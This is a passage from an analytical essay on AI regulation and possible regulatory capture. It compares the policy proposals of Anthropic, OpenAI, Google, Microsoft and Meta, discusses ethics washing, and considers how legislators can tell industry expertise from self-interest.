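*Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) also models two firms, one of which sells a better product, but its result is less flattering to leaders. The difference in quality softens competition, so both firms can charge more. A minimum standard forces the weaker firm to improve, which makes the products more alike and increases price competition. The leader then improves its product too. The working-paper version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, finds that customers buy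 more, at lower prices, and that society gains.

If the leader commits to a level of quality before the regulator sets the standard, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off. This is probably because a strict standard can no longer push the leader to improve, so the regulator gains less from being strict.

In Denicolò's model the leading company wants a law, while in this one it wants the law to be weak. Both could be true of an AI developer that markets itself partly on safety, because it would like a law that burdens its rivals but is weak enough to leave it visibly ahead of them.

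Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between passing a law and issuing the rules that put it into effect, because leaders can use the time to commit themselves. Illinois, for example, left about eighteen months between passing its audit requirement and the first audits. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI are working out with their evaluators what an outside assessment involves, and what they settle on may become the accepted meaning of an audit.

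The evidence is clearer that omissions spread from one text to the next. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal published in June mainly for the US government, took much of its definition of a critical safety incident from state law. Like state law, it would therefore probably not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, called for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which would apparently have excluded agents in a test. The companies need not have planned these omissions, since drafts that start from the same text tend to repeat its gaps.

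### Ethics washing

Critics call voluntary principles "ethics washing" when they serve mainly to avoid regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that such principles can weaken rights people already have, which is worse than delaying new ones. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission didn't just call for it to be implemented. Restating the rights as ethics made them sound optional. The Commission also threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Companies would probably have to violate the rights often and publicly before the Commission acted, and until then the guidelines gave victims no remedy.

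Wagner uses Google DeepMind as his corporate example. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

The Commission eventually proposed the AI Act, so voluntary ethics did not prevent a law. However, the proposal left out the right to an explanation, which gives some support to Wagner's fear that ethics would replace rights.

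In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that companies have used the language of ethics to support deregulation, but objects that the backlash against this trivialises moral philosophy. Principles can also reduce harm while legislators are still deliberating. A lender that tests its scoring model for bias under a voluntary code may correct an unfair model years before a statute would require it.

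Wagner, too, accepts voluntary commitments under certain conditions. He wants companies to involve outsiders early, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions and keep to a stable, justified list of standards. He also wants them to state what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law, and he says the commitments must not replace rights. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly meets the condition of independent oversight. But Anthropic's safety framework no longer includes the promise to pause, so it would probably not meet the condition of stable standards.

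### What the largest developers asked for

By autumn 2026 several of the largest developers were asking for binding rules, which would be surprising if their principles existed only to avoid law. In June Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and proposed a regulator like the one for aviation. In July *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, with the United States in charge.

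*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. The table combines its findings with Anthropic's and OpenAI's June proposals. Microsoft's entry is based mainly on a 2023 paper, so the company's current view may differ.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency can block dangerous models, perhaps only by going to court | Regular reviews by independent evaluators, perhaps assigned at random |
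| OpenAI | A compulsory federal evaluation that cannot block the release | Yearly audits, plus assessments by certified organisations |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
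| Meta | No review; developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

The main disagreement is over who can stop a release. Mark Zuckerberg argued that delaying one "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. OpenAI's position is unclear. Its June blueprint would give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, no power to block a model, and would let a developer release one if the center missed its deadline. But Constantin counted OpenAI's chief executive among those who wanted a body that could restrict access to dangerous models.

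Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on federal pre-emption. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws and then override them on frontier safety. Anthropic would accept this override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the functions that Congress expressly took over. Google has taken no explicit position.

AI companies often propose rules that resemble their own practices. Anthropic, which publishes risk reports and has METR's staff in its offices, wants the law to require risk reports and independent evaluators. Google wants a regulator to build on existing safety frameworks. A company seeking an advantage would propose such rules, but so would an honest company that had tried these methods and found them useful.

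Some of Anthropic's requests would work against Anthropic itself, including fines that rise with worldwide revenue and a power to block its models. It also says that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic may still benefit indirectly. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Amodei's account of the risks helps build market confidence in Anthropic ahead of a share listing.

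### Stated positions and lobbying

American lobbying disclosures show which bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but not what it asked for. Its conduct on particular bills is more informative. In June 2026 OpenAI wanted SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier, to be part of the foundation for federal law.

The change may have come because two states had already legislated and a third was about to. Once OpenAI had to comply with state laws anyway, a single federal law along the same lines would add few obligations and could spare it stricter laws. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the change, because it came a month after the blueprint.

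OpenAI also now supports yearly audits, a requirement New York dropped from its law under industry pressure. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for the removal. Anthropic has been more consistent on transparency, supporting disclosure laws since 2025.

### Objections from smaller developers and civil society

The Canadian developer Cohere objects mainly to who writes the rules. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the largest companies of forming a "cartel". He cites the credit-rating industry as a precedent. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status and never published criteria for others to join them. The firms earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised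 firms, and they went on to give risky mortgage securities their top rating.

This comparison applies better to evaluators than to developers. Anthropic anticipated part of it by proposing published standards and pooled funding for evaluators, who would be randomly assigned to developers. But it also suggested licensing evaluators, and a licence with unclear criteria would create the barrier that Gomez describes. Gomez has a stake in this too, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

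The largest companies have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request "a ruse". Companies do need to be able to warn each other about attacks without fear of prosecution. But rivals that agree on how fast to release new models are jointly limiting what they sell, which is behaving like a cartel even if their motive is safety. Legislators could protect the exchange of safety information without permitting agreements on pace, or could have a public body supervise any such agreement.

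Civil society critics add that people outside the industry have too little say. Pielemeier and colleagues want rules grounded in human rights that clearly assign responsibility and liability. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) argues that the September pledge turned self-regulation into state policy while governments of the Global South looked on without taking part.

### How far the replies succeed

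These laws exempt small developers, which largely answers the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic's proposal, for example, covers only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. But the exemption does not help a company that has just crossed the threshold and must compete with far larger ones, and large customers may demand the same documents from exempt suppliers.

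Another reply is that regulators need the companies' knowledge. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, found that no federal agency had the resources to audit AI systems. It also warned that disclosure works only if officials can verify what they receive, and that even useful rules may favour powerful incumbents. A regulator who cannot check a system card also cannot check a company's claim that a stricter rule is impractical. Guha and colleagues therefore recommended starting with rules that inform the government, such as requirements to report harmful incidents, before heavier regulation.

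The most persuasive reply is that legislators can strengthen a weak first law. Illinois added yearly audits less than a year after California passed its law without them. Federal pre-emption could end this process, since states could no longer experiment and only Congress could make improvements. The history of credit score disclosure is a warning, since Congress seems to have copied California's rule rather than improved on it.

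### Telling capture from expertise

A company's willingness to accept a costly rule is weak evidence of good faith, because in Denicolò's model the leader willingly pays more if its rival has to pay even more. Support for a rule that costs the company more than it costs its competitors would be stronger evidence. Meta would have to change a lot to meet the disclosure duties that Anthropic proposes, so its support for them would be more convincing than Anthropic's.

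Legislators can also test technical reasons for weakening a bill, such as the concern that auditors in California would not be ready before 2030. That concern was probably exaggerated if competent auditors are working in Illinois in 2028, but it reflected useful expertise if the Illinois audits are superficial.

A company's reaction when someone finds a gap in the law can also indicate whether it wants to keep that gap. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to preserve the gap, though the narrow definition of an incident it proposed would leave part of the gap open.

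The law's effects on competition will take longer to appear. Rising market concentration alone would be weak evidence that the law favors large companies, because the cost of training frontier models could push smaller developers out anyway. Companies near the $500 million threshold would provide better evidence. If they limited their growth or sold themselves to larger rivals to avoid the duties, the law would be protecting the leading companies. If they crossed the threshold and complied with little difficulty, the fear that disclosure rules shut out competitors would look exaggerated.
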